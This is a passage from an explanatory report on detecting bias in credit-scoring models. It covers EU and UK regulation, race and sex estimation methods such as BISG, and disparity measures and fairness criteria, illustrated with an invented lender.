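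The act's scope is uncertain too. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, but it is unclear which statistical models do that, a question raised in the title of Poretschkin's paper on scorecards. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) address which uses count as high-risk. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), the draft treats mortgages as an essential service and premium credit cards as non-essential, which leaves the status of an ordinary personal loan unclear. But according to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, the same draft covers any system that evaluates a person's creditworthiness, whatever else it does.

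Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text. Providers must examine their data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will assess. A lender's repayment records leave out the applicants it refused, and the act does not specify how large a gap is acceptable or how to fill it.

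Providers must test each system against metrics and thresholds that they define in advance and that suit its purpose. The invented lender's model would pass if the lender set the maximum gap in approval rates at 25 percentage points, but fail if it set the maximum at 10. A regulator could object that a 25-point limit was inappropriate, but the act contains no figure it could cite.

The act also requires human oversight. Deployers must assign competent people who can understand the system's limits, watch for overreliance on it, and override it. These people may catch errors that a model cannot detect, such as a default recorded against the wrong person. The power to override also gives them discretion, so lenders need to check both the overrides and the scores for direct discrimination.

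Before first using a credit model, a lender must assess its effects on fundamental rights. It must identify the groups the model is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, set out what it will do if those risks materialize, and send the results to a regulator. The European Commission has published a related method for EU-funded researchers, which rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels. The method uses no numeric scores and does not average across rights, according to Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. Keeping the ratings separate stops a benefit to one right from hiding harm to another, but two assessors could rate the same disparity differently.

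### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A lender needs some information about applicants' ethnicity to check its model for ethnic bias, but EU data protection law normally forbids lenders to use such information. A new Article 4a of the AI Act, in force since July 27, 2026, makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Lenders can use this exception now to prepare for the 2027 requirements.

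The exception applies only if the work is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. The lender must protect the data with measures such as pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes, and must restrict and document access. It may not pass the data to other parties. It must record why it needed the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

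The original act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus extended it to deployers and to other AI systems, so a bank can now test a model it bought. But the ban on sharing data appears to prevent the bank from sending applicants' ethnicity to the model's developer, who may be the only one able to fix the problem. The ban also makes independent audits harder.

Article 4a permits lenders to use sensitive data, but many lenders have never recorded ethnicity, and applicants may not want to disclose it. Bias by sex or age is easier to test for because neither is a special category of data that needs this exception.

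### Britain's regulator and its research

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Lenders must obey the Equality Act and the rules of the FCA, whose Consumer Duty has required firms since 2023 to monitor whether some groups of customers get different outcomes. Neither the Act nor the rules set a numerical limit on such differences. A rejected applicant normally has six months to sue under the Equality Act, compared with five years under ECOA. British data protection law lets organizations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor whether people are treated equally, subject to safeguards.

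The FCA has studied bias in models but has not turned its findings into requirements. Its literature review of December 2024 found that data biased by past decisions, historical exclusion and unrepresentative samples were the main potential source of bias in models. *FCA conducts literature review on bias in supervised machine learning* (Financial Institutions News, 2024) reported that developers can add to this bias through the variables and type of model they choose. The law firm CMS notes that the review is not guidance for firms.

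A study of mortgage prices published by the FCA in February 2025 found no apparent difference in price by ethnicity, sex, sexual orientation or health condition after controlling for risk and type of mortgage, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes AI research note on price differences by demographic characteristics* (2025). The groups tended to have different types of mortgage. The study is useful evidence that lenders do not charge similar borrowers different prices for the same product, but it cannot rule out indirect discrimination, because controlling for the type of mortgage removes any price difference that arises when one group more often ends up with an expensive type.

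Financial Institutions News reported that the study also could not establish whether every group had the same access to mortgages, and that its samples were too small to compare individual minority ethnic groups. The Financial Services Consumer Panel, which advises the FCA, found that most experts it consulted assumed that firms' use of personal data disadvantages people with protected characteristics, but that the systems' opacity makes it hard to prove the algorithms are responsible.

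## Estimating applicants' race and sex for testing

A lender needs to know applicants' race and sex to compare approval rates between groups. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires American mortgage lenders to record and report this information. Other consumer lenders are generally not allowed to ask for it, so they test their models with estimates, which can make a gap in approval rates look much smaller or larger than it is.

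### When lenders may ask

Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking about race, ethnicity or sex when someone applies for a credit card, car loan or student loan. The ban makes it harder for staff to discriminate, because they cannot easily use information that isn't in the file, but it also makes discrimination harder to detect.

An exception for testing allows a lender to ask applicants to state their race and sex voluntarily, on the understanding that their answers will not affect the decision and will be used only to check compliance (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018, *Fairness Under Unawareness*). Many lenders are still reluctant to collect the data. Black and colleagues suggest that one reason is that the law requires lenders who collect it to test for discrimination.

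Small-business lenders will soon have to ask about the race, ethnicity and sex of a business's main owners. Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires them to collect this and other data on applications from small, women-owned and minority-owned businesses. The CFPB's May 2026 revision dropped many details but kept the information that the statute names, according to Mayer Brown's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule on Small Business Lending Data Collection* (2026). Lenders must comply from January 1, 2028, with a grace period for good-faith errors through the end of that year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The agency has said it may expand the data later.

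### How BISG works

The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), estimates race from a person's surname and address. It uses census data on the racial makeup of people with each surname and on where people of each race live. Health researchers developed it to study disparities in care.

Let r be a race, s a surname and g a place. Bayes' rule gives the probability that someone with that surname and address is of race r:

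P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / P(g | s)

The census tables do not supply P(g | r, s), the share of people of race r with surname s who live in area g. BISG uses P(g | r) instead, the share of all people of race r who live there. P(g | s) is the same for every race, so the probability of race r given s and g is proportional to P(r | s) × P(g | r). Dividing each race's product by the sum of the products makes the probabilities add up to 1.

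Suppose half the people with an applicant's surname belong to group one and half to group two, and the applicant's neighborhood is home to 0.1% of group one and 0.01% of group two. Multiplying the surname and neighborhood figures gives 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for group one and 0.5 × 0.0001 = 0.00005 for group two. The probability that the applicant belongs to group one is 0.0005 / (0.0005 + 0.00005), or about 91%.

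If group two is ten times as large as group one, the neighborhood would have equal numbers of each, but a surname split evenly between the groups would be ten times as common within group one. Residents with that surname would therefore belong to group one ten times as often as to group two, which is why the estimate is so high.

Surnames are better at identifying Hispanic and Asian applicants than Black ones. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, point out that Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery. Of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans, Jackson is the only one whose bearers are mostly Black (53%). BISG therefore depends heavily on the address to identify Black applicants. A variant called BIFSG also uses first names.

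### When surname and address are not independent

Replacing P(g | r, s) with P(g | r) is valid only if surname and place of residence are independent among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other.

Broad racial categories also undermine BISG's assumption that surnames within a racial group don't vary by location. Many Filipino Americans have Spanish surnames, such as Santos, that are also common among Hispanic Americans. The name Santos is good evidence that someone is Asian in a Filipino neighborhood, but much weaker evidence in a Chinese neighborhood. BISG treats the two neighborhoods alike if they are home to the same share of each racial group, because its tables do not divide Asian Americans by origin.

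*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (Greengard and Gelman, 2023) addresses the problem by adding data from voter lists on where people with each surname live. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies generally find even the standard method's probabilities to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people to whom BISG gives a 70% chance of being Black are Black. But well-calibrated probabilities can still give a poor estimate of the gap between groups.

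### Estimating sex

Lenders estimate sex from first names. If 98% of the people with a given name are women, an applicant with that name has an estimated 98% chance of being a woman. The Social Security Administration publishes counts of names by sex and year of birth, so analysts can also account for age. This helps with names like Leslie, which parents once gave mostly to boys and later mostly to girls. Estimates are less reliable for names that both sexes share or that are rare in American records. Coots and colleagues used first names to estimate sex and BISG to estimate race in their audit of an online lender.

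### From probabilities to a measured gap

An analyst can assign each applicant to the most likely group, or count the applicant partly in each group according to the probabilities. Suppose the invented lender knows only each applicant's district, and that North is 80% group A and South is 80% group B. The first method counts everyone in North as A and everyone in South as B. The second counts each applicant in North as 0.8 of a person in A and 0.2 of a person in B, and the reverse in South.

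The table gives the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, under three policies.

| Lender's policy | Actual gap | Likeliest group | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the low and middle bands | 20 | 12 | 7.2 |
| Approve the low band everywhere and the middle band only in North | 46 | 50 | 30 |
| Approve everyone in North and nobody in South | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Weighting is accurate when approval depends only on the district, because neighbors from different groups then have the same chance of a loan. When group A does better than group B within each district, weighting counts some of A's approvals as B's and some of B's refusals as A's. Chen and colleagues show that the error in a group's estimated approval rate equals minus the average within-district covariance between group membership and approval, divided by the group's share of all applicants. Under the lender's usual policy,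 the covariance for group A is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032. Dividing by A's share of one half gives 0.064, so the estimate for A is 6.4 points too low. The estimate for B is too high by the same amount, so the estimated gap is 7.2 points instead of the true 20.

Assigning each applicant to the most likely group has the same problem, and it also exaggerates differences between districts. When the lender restricts lending in South, members of group B in North have a better chance of approval, but this method counts them as members of A. The measured gap can be too small or too big, depending on which effect is larger.

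Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which they knew the applicants' actual race. Labeling people by the makeup of their census tract overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Some analysts label only people whose probability exceeds a threshold and leave out the rest. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. The public data did not include surnames, so these figures do not show how large the errors would be with BISG itself.

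*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) argues that analysts should report a range of possible gaps instead of a single one. The invented lender approves 86% of applicants in North and 74% in South under its usual policy. If everyone it refused belonged to group B, the gap would be 40 points in favor of A. If it refused as many people from group A as the figures allow, the gap would be 28 points in favor of B. The district data alone are consistent with both extremes and every gap in between.

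When the three researchers calculated such ranges for mortgage applications, using county and income to estimate race, every range included both the true gap and zero. Using surnames as well would have narrowed the ranges. The extremes can also be implausible. For example, a 28-point gap in favor of B would require the invented lender to refuse everyone from group A in South and approve 92.5% of group B there. A range is still useful because it shows how much a single estimate depends on assumptions about how the lender treats neighbors from different groups.

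### How large the errors are

BISG assigns the wrong race to 15.1% of Florida voters, according to figures cited in *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a newer model for fair lending. But the error rate for a particular group can be much higher than the overall rate. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used BIFSG to label 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. BIFSG was right for 81% of them, but it labeled 32% of the Black voters as white.

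They then matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and sex. Black voters faced premiums that were higher than white voters' by $2.66 a month using self-reported race and by $3.42 using the estimated labels. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the gap to $1.71, but the errors were also correlated with the racial makeup and income of postcodes, which were related to premiums. For Hispanic and white voters, the estimated labels reduced the gap from $3.55 to $3.32. Because these premiums varied only by postcode, age and sex, the study resembles the case in which the invented lender decides entirely by district. It probably makes overstatement of gaps look more common than it would be for a lender that assesses each applicant's finances.

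Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG greatly understated the racial gap in approvals on an online marketplace for small-business loans, where lenders approved only about 8% of applications. When they classified owners by race using LinkedIn photographs, the approval rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for non-Black applicants than for Black applicants. With BISG, the gap was 1.3 points, or 43% smaller. They assigned the BISG labels at random in proportion to each person's probabilities, which on average gives the same gap as weighting. Chen and colleagues' analysis therefore predicts this result if lenders approve Black applicants less often than other people with similar names and addresses.

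The errors were also related to income and education. BISG more often failed to identify Black business owners who had postgraduate degrees, and more often labeled non-Black owners as Black if they lived in poorer areas with many Black residents. A lender that regulators judge by BISG can therefore improve its figures by lending to people with a high BISG probability of being Black, whether or not they are. In a model that Greenwald and colleagues fitted to their data, a rule that eliminated the gap measured by BISG left about a quarter of the actual gap.

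### Newer methods

In *Imputing Race* (2026), Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez tested seven methods on 267,212 loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal lending program for small businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which borrowers had reported their race. They compared how often borrowers of each race got their loans from online lenders. BIFSG overstated the difference between Hispanic and white borrowers by more than 40%, while NamePrism, a machine-learning method, understated it by about 30%. BISG and two other methods reversed the difference between Hispanic and Asian borrowers. In a 2023 paper on the limits of algorithmic measures of race, Chernenko and Scharfstein had also found that common methods can perform poorly. However, Rieke, Hsu and colleagues found in *Imperfect Inferences* that estimated race reliably identified the direction of disparities in ride-hailing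 data.

BIRDiE gave the closest estimates overall of the gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. McCartan and colleagues designed it to correct the error in weighting by comparing surnames within the same place. Suppose the applicants in North have two equally common surnames, and 90% of people with the first are in group A, compared with 70% of people with the second. The invented lender's usual policy would approve 88% of people with the first surname and 84% of people with the second. The share in group A differs by 20 points and the approval rate by 4 points, which implies a gap of 4 / 0.2 = 20 points between the groups, the correct figure.

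BIRDiE works only if surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that it estimated gaps involving Asian borrowers less accurately, probably because Asian surnames reveal national origins that are associated with different economic circumstances. A lender that uses BIRDiE should therefore check its results against another method, particularly for Asian applicants.

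### Do regulators still accept BISG?

The CFPB used BISG to support a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally Bank in 2013, and brought similar cases until 2016. Critics questioned whether estimates of race were reliable enough for cases with such large consequences. In 2014 the agency published a paper describing its method. According to Black and colleagues, many lenders took this as tacit permission to use BISG themselves. An engineer told the researchers that firms tested mainly for race and sex, and had little interest in other protected characteristics, because testing for those two satisfied regulators.

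As federal regulators have retreated from disparate impact, they have stopped encouraging lenders to estimate applicants' race and sex, but they have not banned it. Some state insurance regulators have moved in the other direction. According to Xin and colleagues, New York's guidance to insurers and Colorado's draft testing rules are both written on the assumption that insurers will infer race when they don't have data on it.

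### Should lenders collect the data?

The main argument for asking applicants directly is accuracy. Using estimates, the invented lender could mistake a 20-point gap for a 7.2-point gap and decide that it needed no further attention. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article, argues that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. Greenwald and colleagues estimate that evaluating lenders using borrowers' actual race, rather than estimates of it, would increase lending to Black borrowers but would also shift loans toward richer and better-educated areas.

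Opponents worry that lenders could misuse data on race and sex. An applicant who suspects misuse may refuse to answer or not apply. Lenders can reduce the risk by restricting access. At many of the firms that Black and colleagues studied, only a separate compliance team could see the data. One firm let its modelers run an automatic bias test but limited the number of runs, because repeated runs could indirectly reveal applicants' demographics. Rules on access and deletion could add protection. The EU imposes such rules when sensitive data is used to look for bias. Lenders also face a legal risk, because a test may produce evidence against them.

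Voluntary questions about race and sex may not produce representative data. In the main Paycheck Protection Program sample that Greenwald and colleagues began with, borrowers reported their race for fewer than 20% of loans. If people who answer differ from those who don't, the measured gap between groups may be wrong.

A loan officer who discriminates acts on the race they perceive, so photographs may sometimes be better evidence of disparate treatment than self-reported race. The difference between perceived and self-reported race matters less for an automated model that never sees the applicant, and using photographs would raise its own privacy problems.

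The case for collecting data on applicants' race and sex is stronger than the case against it, provided that the people who build models and approve loans cannot see individual answers. A lender needs answers only from a random sample of applicants. With a high response rate, the sample would show how approvals differ between groups within the same district, which names and addresses alone cannot show.

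## Measuring disparities in approvals and prices

Once a lender knows or has estimated its applicants' race and sex, it can compare approvals, estimated risk, prices, defaults or profits, either across all applicants or only among those with similar finances. The choice can change the conclusion. The invented lender, for example, appears to disadvantage group B on some of these measures and to favor it on others.

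### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio (AIR) is a protected group's approval rate divided by the comparison group's. If a lender approves 70% of applicants in group B, the protected group, and 90% of applicants in group A, its AIR is 70/90, or about 0.78.

Lenders borrowed a benchmark for this ratio from employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The hypothetical lender falls just below 80% and would reach it by approving 20 more people from group B. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

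The rule is now losing its official status in employment. The federal personnel office dropped the guidelines that contain it, effective July 31, 2026, after a Justice Department opinion that they conflict with Title VII, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the EEOC has sent its own plan to rescind them to the White House for review. The National Law Review noted that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Lenders used the four-fifths mark only as a rule of thumb, so they can keep using it.

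Many prefer a stricter threshold. The civil rights law firm Relman Colfax monitored the online lending platform Upstart under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) uses a threshold of 0.90, which the firm says is common in lenders' internal tests. The firm argues that a stricter threshold suits automated models because developers can predict fairly precisely the effect of changing the inputs, whereas an employer may struggle to tell whether a different hiring test would work. Regulators have not chosen a measure or a threshold, and one lawyer complained to Black and colleagues of "no concrete, crispy, guidance".

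The AIR depends on the cut-off as well as the model (Atif and Giudici, 2026, *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*). With the same risk estimates, the invented lender would have an AIR of 0.50 at a 10% cut-off and 1.00 if it approved everyone.

The AIR compares approval rates, so it can be close to 1 even when denial rates differ greatly. A lender that approved 99% of group A and 97% of group B would have an AIR of 0.98, although it denied group B three times as often as group A. Some lenders also report the marginal effect, which in its simplest form is the difference between the two approval rates. It is 2 percentage points for this lender and 20 for the one in the earlier example.

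Neither figure measures how well a lender selects creditworthy applicants. If the invented lender chose 700 members of group B by lottery, its AIR would still be 0.78, but its expected profit on the group would fall from 65,000 to 3,500 and many safe borrowers would go without loans. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) criticize fair lending law for focusing on approval rates and interest rates and neglecting how accurately models identify creditworthy people in each group.

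### The standardized mean difference

The standardized mean difference (SMD) compares averages instead of decisions:

SMD = (mean of group B − mean of group A) / standard deviation

The invented lender's average estimated risk is 19.5% for group B and 11.5% for group A. Dividing this 8-point gap by the standard deviation within the groups, about 12.4 points, gives an SMD of 0.65. Relman Colfax divides by the standard deviation of all applicants, here 13.0 points, which gives 0.61. Both figures are about twice the 0.30 that the firm treats as large enough to matter.

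The SMD does not depend on a cut-off, so it is useful for judging a model before the lender has set one, and for comparing interest rates and credit limits. For the same reason, it cannot show whether a gap in risk estimates changes any decision. The invented lender's SMD would be 0.65 even if the lender approved every applicant.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a costly gap look small when prices vary widely. If a lender's interest rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a gap of 1.5 points between two groups' average rates would not exceed the 0.30 threshold. On a balance of 10,000, that gap is about 150 a year in extra interest.

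In data from early 2021, Relman Colfax found that Upstart's model gave Black, Hispanic and female applicants somewhat higher prices, but none of these gaps reached 0.30. Only the approval gap for Black applicants crossed the firm's threshold. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found that this gap crossed the threshold again. *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), published by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers when the project ended, said the monitor had found approval disparities for Black applicants but no pricing disparities. In tests like these, "no disparity" may only mean that the gap was below the threshold.

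### Statistical and practical significance

A test of statistical significance asks whether chance could easily explain a gap. For approval rates, analysts usually calculate

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the approval rate for everyone. They generally call a gap significant if z is above about 2, because chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. The result depends heavily on the number of applicants.

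| Applicants in each group | Approval rates | AIR | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% and 70% | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 90% and 70% | 0.78 | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 80% and 79.5% | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 80% and 79.5% | 0.99 | 2.8 |

A gap of half a percentage point will be statistically significant at a large lender, while a gap of 20 points may not be at a very small one. Lenders usually add a test of practical significance, such as an adverse impact ratio (AIR) below 0.90, before they investigate further.

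Courts disagree about whether a challenger must also show practical significance. A federal appeals court held in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) that workers did not have to show it at step one of a disparate impact case, but another appeals court took it into account in a 2021 case against an Arizona water district.

Relman Colfax gives another reason for ignoring small gaps. Suppose a new model would raise the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lower it for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A lender that refused to worsen any statistically significant gap might have to reject the new model.

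### Comparing applicants with similar finances

All of these measures compare whole groups, whose finances may differ. In the invented lender's low and middle bands, everyone gets a loan, and in the high band nobody does, so the 20-point gap disappears once an analyst compares people in the same band. Real models use too many variables for such a simple comparison. Analysts use regression instead, which in its simplest form fits an equation such as

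approval = a + b × group + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The x's are risk factors such as income and debt, and b estimates how much approval differs between groups when those factors are equal. This is also a marginal effect, but it accounts for risk.

If the analyst lacks a factor that the lender used, b can be wrong, a problem known as omitted-variable bias. Suppose the analyst can see only whether an applicant is in the invented lender's low band. Among applicants outside that band, the lender approves 75% of group A and 57% of group B. The analyst would find an 18-point gap between people who look alike in the data, because a larger share of those from group B are in the high band. Omitted variables can also hide discrimination if the missing factor favors the group that the lender treats worse. Coots and colleagues warn that the risk is greater with online lenders, whose models may use thousands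 of variables that outsiders do not have.

The equation above can mislead because it assumes that approvals fall steadily as risk rises, while the invented lender's approvals drop suddenly at its cut-off. Fitting the equation to the lender's own risk estimates would produce an estimate that group B applicants were 3.4 percentage points more likely to be approved than equally risky applicants from group A.

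Adjusting for too many variables can also hide a disparity. The invented lender in the earlier example approves everyone in North and nobody in South, so a regression that adjusted for district would find no disparity, despite the 60-point gap between the groups. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) makes this point about redlining, the refusal to lend in minority neighborhoods, and proposes adjusting only for estimated risk. If each of the invented lender's risk bands had the same split between districts, the policy would approve 80% of low-band applicants from group A and 20% of those from group B, so the gap would still appear after adjusting for risk.

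A regression that includes every input to a group-blind model, in the form the model uses, will always show no effect of group membership, because people with the same inputs get the same decision. This is true even if half the inputs are proxies for race. Such a regression can show whether staff overrode the model for one group, but not whether the model itself discriminates.

For a similar reason, Relman Colfax did not adjust its measures for credit criteria. Adjusting for a risk score assumes that no equally good score has a smaller disparity, and the search for alternatives is meant to test that assumption. The firm considers adjusted comparisons more useful for decisions left to people's discretion.

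### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder reported a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, made the credit decisions.

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 applicants from New York. Men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. For each complaint the department received, Goldman Sachs could explain its decision by factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Many of the couples involved shared their finances but had different credit records. In some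 cases, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one held several credit cards and the other only one.

This is good evidence that Goldman Sachs did not hold women to a stricter standard. It is weaker evidence about disparate impact, because the department did not publish unadjusted approval rates or credit limits for men and women, or list the variables it adjusted for. If wives are less often named on mortgages, a model that rewards a mortgage history could give women lower limits, and a regression that holds mortgage history equal would not show this. The department acknowledged that income, assets and credit history can reflect past discrimination. A challenger could have asked whether the bank could predict repayment as well with information that disadvantaged women less.

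### Why default rates mislead

An outcome test checks for discrimination using what happened after the lender made its decisions. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, trace the idea to the economist Gary Becker, who wanted to avoid the problem of omitted variables. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard than group A, the people it accepts from group B should default less often than those it accepts from group A. An analyst can compare default rates without knowing what the lender knew about each applicant.

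This test gives the wrong answer for the invented lender, which applies the same cut-off to everyone. Its approved borrowers default at 8.3% in group A and 10.7% in group B, which suggests that it is more lenient toward group B. The rates differ because 57% of its borrowers from group B are in the middle band, compared with 33% of those from group A.

Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality. A lender's standard is best judged by its marginal applicants, those it only just accepts, but an average default rate also includes everyone who qualified easily. Comparing average rates can therefore hide serious discrimination. The hypothetical lender could reject 250 of the 400 middle-band applicants from group B, while accepting all those from group A, before the two groups' default rates became equal.

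Comparing marginal borrowers avoids the problem but requires a way to identify them. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) estimated that 6.9% of marginal minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of other marginal borrowers. The difference was too small to reject the hypothesis that the bank applied the same standard to both groups.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, developed a "threshold test" that jointly estimates each group's range of risk and the standard applied to that group. Using it on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that inframarginality could make the ordinary outcome test misleading in practice.

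Gaebler and Goel suggest drawing a conclusion only when approval rates and outcomes both indicate that the same group faced a stricter standard. This method is reliable under an assumption about how risk varies within the groups. The invented lender's figures conflict, so the method supports no conclusion about it. If the lender rejected 300 of the middle-band applicants from group B, that group would have both a lower approval rate and a lower default rate (7.5%), and both tests would indicate that group B faced a stricter standard.

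### Becker's profit test

Becker also proposed comparing profits. A lender prejudiced against a group will lend to its members only if it earns more from them, so their loans should be more profitable. Coots and colleagues measure profit by the internal rate of return, the annual discount rate at which a borrower's payments are worth the amount lent. They found lower returns on loans to men and Black borrowers at an online lender.

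The test works only if prices reflect risk. The invented lender charges everyone the same and earns an average of 117 per loan to group A and 93 per loan to group B. This gap is again due to inframarginality, though it looks like favoritism toward group B. Suppose the lender instead earned 147 on each repaid loan in the low band and 259 on each in the middle band. Its expected profit would be 100 on every loan, and the two groups would be equally profitable despite their different default rates.

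With those prices, the test can detect an unjustified markup. If the lender added the surcharge of 50 from the earlier example, 20% of low-band borrowers in group A and 40% of those in group B would pay it. The lender's average profit would rise to 106 on loans to group A and 108 on loans to group B, and within the low band to about 110 and 119. The difference is easier to see within the low band because middle-band borrowers pay no surcharge.

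The test assumes that lenders care only about average profit, but many want a higher return on riskier loans to compensate for uncertainty. If the invented lender aimed for 100 on low-band loans and 140 on middle-band ones, it would earn 113 per loan from group A and 123 from group B while applying the same rule to both. Coots and colleagues recommend checking whether the more profitable group is also riskier. If it is, at least part of the gap may be a premium for risk.

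Becker's reasoning also depends on competition pushing lenders toward the same expected return on every loan. Where competition is weak, profits may differ even without prejudice, because a lender can charge more to people who have few other offers. Coots and colleagues do not consider this a flaw in the test, because they regard such markups as unlawful if they fall more heavily on a protected group.

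Profits are of little use for measuring disparities in denials, because a lender earns nothing on loans it does not make. If the invented lender randomly denied half of the group B applicants it would otherwise approve, and priced the remaining loans fairly, its profit per loan would stay the same, but its AIR would fall from 0.78 to 0.39.

### Matching the measure to the legal question

| Legal question | Most useful measure |
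|---|---|
| Does a model or policy have an unequal effect? | AIR for approvals and SMD for prices, unadjusted, with tests of significance |
| Did staff treat similar applicants differently? | Regression that adjusts for the lender's legitimate criteria |
| Does risk explain the difference in prices? | Profit per loan, or a price gap adjusted only for estimated risk |
| Does the model's accuracy justify the disparity? | Predicted and actual default rates within each group |
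| Would another model do less harm? | AIR or SMD of both models, alongside their accuracy |

A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution compares a model's predictions for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it does not worsen the historical disparity. The invented lender's model would pass this test because it correctly predicts default rates of 11.5% and 19.5%. Those accurate predictions would help the lender justify its model at step two of a disparate impact case, but a challenger could still win at step three by presenting an equally accurate model that approved more of group B.

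## Fairness criteria and why they conflict

A fairness criterion requires some quantity, such as the approval rate, to be the same for every group. Computer scientists have proposed many such criteria, and four are central to the debate about credit. The hypothetical lender meets only one of the four, even though it applies the same cut-off to everyone.

### The four criteria

Let D = 1 mean that the lender approves an applicant and Y = 1 that the applicant would repay. G is the applicant's group and S is the estimated risk of default. Approval is the "positive" decision, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the approval rate among applicants who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the approval rate among those who would default.

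- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay: P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equalized odds adds the same requirement for people who would default: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).
- Calibration requires people with the same estimated risk to default equally often: P(Y = 0 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 0 | S = s, G = B) for every s.

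| Criterion | Quantity compared | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 90% | 70% | No |
| Equal opportunity | TPR | 93.2% | 77.6% | No |
| Equalized odds | TPR and FPR | 93.2% and 65.2% | 77.6% and 38.5% | No |
| Calibration | Default rate in each risk band | 5%, 15%, 40% | 5%, 15%, 40% | Yes |

A real lender could not fill in the middle two rows from its own records, because it never learns which denied applicants would have repaid. If the invented lender counted only the 1,600 people it approved, both rates would be 100% in both groups, and the lender would appear to satisfy equalized odds.

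### Why the criteria conflict

The main proofs came out of a dispute about criminal justice. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that defendants rated high-risk reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings could be correct. It also showed that the developer's finding made some difference in error rates unavoidable, because 51% of Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

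The developer's defense relied on predictive parity. In lending, as *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) explains, this criterion requires the people a lender approves to default at the same rate in every group. The share of approved applicants who repay is the positive predictive value (PPV). Suppose a share p of a group's n applicants would repay. The lender approves np × TPR people who repay and n(1 − p) × FPR people who default. Dividing the second number by the first gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, and rearranging gives

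FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

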